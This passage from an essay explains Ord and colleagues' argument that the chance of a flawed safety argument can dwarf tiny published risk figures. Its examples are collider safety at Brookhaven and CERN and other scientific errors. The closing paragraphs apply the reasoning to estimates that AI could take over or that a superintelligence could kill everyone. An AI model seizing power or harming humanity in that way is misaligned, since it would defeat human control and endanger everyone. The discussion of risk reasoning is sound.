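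Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens. This makes the total risk about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

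Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, so one in a thousand isn't a pessimistic estimate of how often scientists make serious mistakes. These mistakes can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory was incomplete, as nobody yet knew about radioactivity. At Castle Bravo the theory was fine but the model left something out. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric.

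Physicists faced this problem when they assessed whether a particle collider at the Brookhaven laboratory in New York could destroy the Earth, for instance by creating a strange form of matter that converted everything it touched. Much of the reassurance came from cosmic rays, which have produced similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. One team put the risk below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

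Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument that it was safe. Even if such disasters were common, anyone able to study the sky would be on a planet that had escaped them, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this by considering how late the Earth formed, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. That answer is more reassuring than the original, but it relies on a model of when planets form, and that model could also be wrong.

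Physicists also misread their own results. Kent points out that one team took its upper limit on the risk to mean that the collider could run safely for 500 million years, when the limit allowed a chance of about 63% that the collider would destroy the Earth within that time. Another team, which included Frank Wilczek, Hawking's co-author in 2014, described limits as high as about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this description, the team withdrew it and said that its theoretical arguments were reassuring enough without the limits. The collider ran for about 25 years without a disaster, but that would have been almost certain even if the risk had been one in 10,000.

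Some reassurances are more extreme. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk about the risks of physics experiments. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a number that small. Mangano's written work with Steven Giddings on CERN's collider is more convincing because three arguments would all have to fail before there was a danger. The first is that any tiny black holes would evaporate. The second is that if they didn't, they could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which known physics suggests they couldn't do. The third is that even if both of those claims were wrong, any black holes that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have formed from cosmic rays and destroyed dense stars that astronomers can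 still see.

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that, with no plausible mechanism either way, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. A harder problem is how to estimate the risk if the safety argument is flawed. They admit that people have very little idea what this number should be for a collider, and the overall estimate depends largely on it. So their argument is a good reason to distrust "one in a billion", but it doesn't establish any particular higher figure.

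Near-certainty that AI will not take over is hard to defend. Suppose someone is 90% sure that Penrose is right about computers and that this rules out a takeover. If they would otherwise put the risk at 10%, they should put it at 1%, not zero. To put it at one in a million, they would have to be 99.999% sure of a disputed argument about the human mind.

Ord and colleagues note that doubts about an argument should also lower an extremely high estimate of risk, just as they raise an extremely low one. Suppose someone thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's argument has an 80% chance of being sound, and puts the risk that a superintelligence kills everyone at 99% if it is sound and 5% if it isn't. Their overall estimate is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 80%, which is still alarming but well short of certainty. If they gave the argument only a 30% chance of being sound, their estimate would be about 33%.

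The correction could raise or lower an estimate in the middle, such as Hinton's 10%. Hinton didn't derive his figure from an argument that anyone can check, so there is no calculation to correct.
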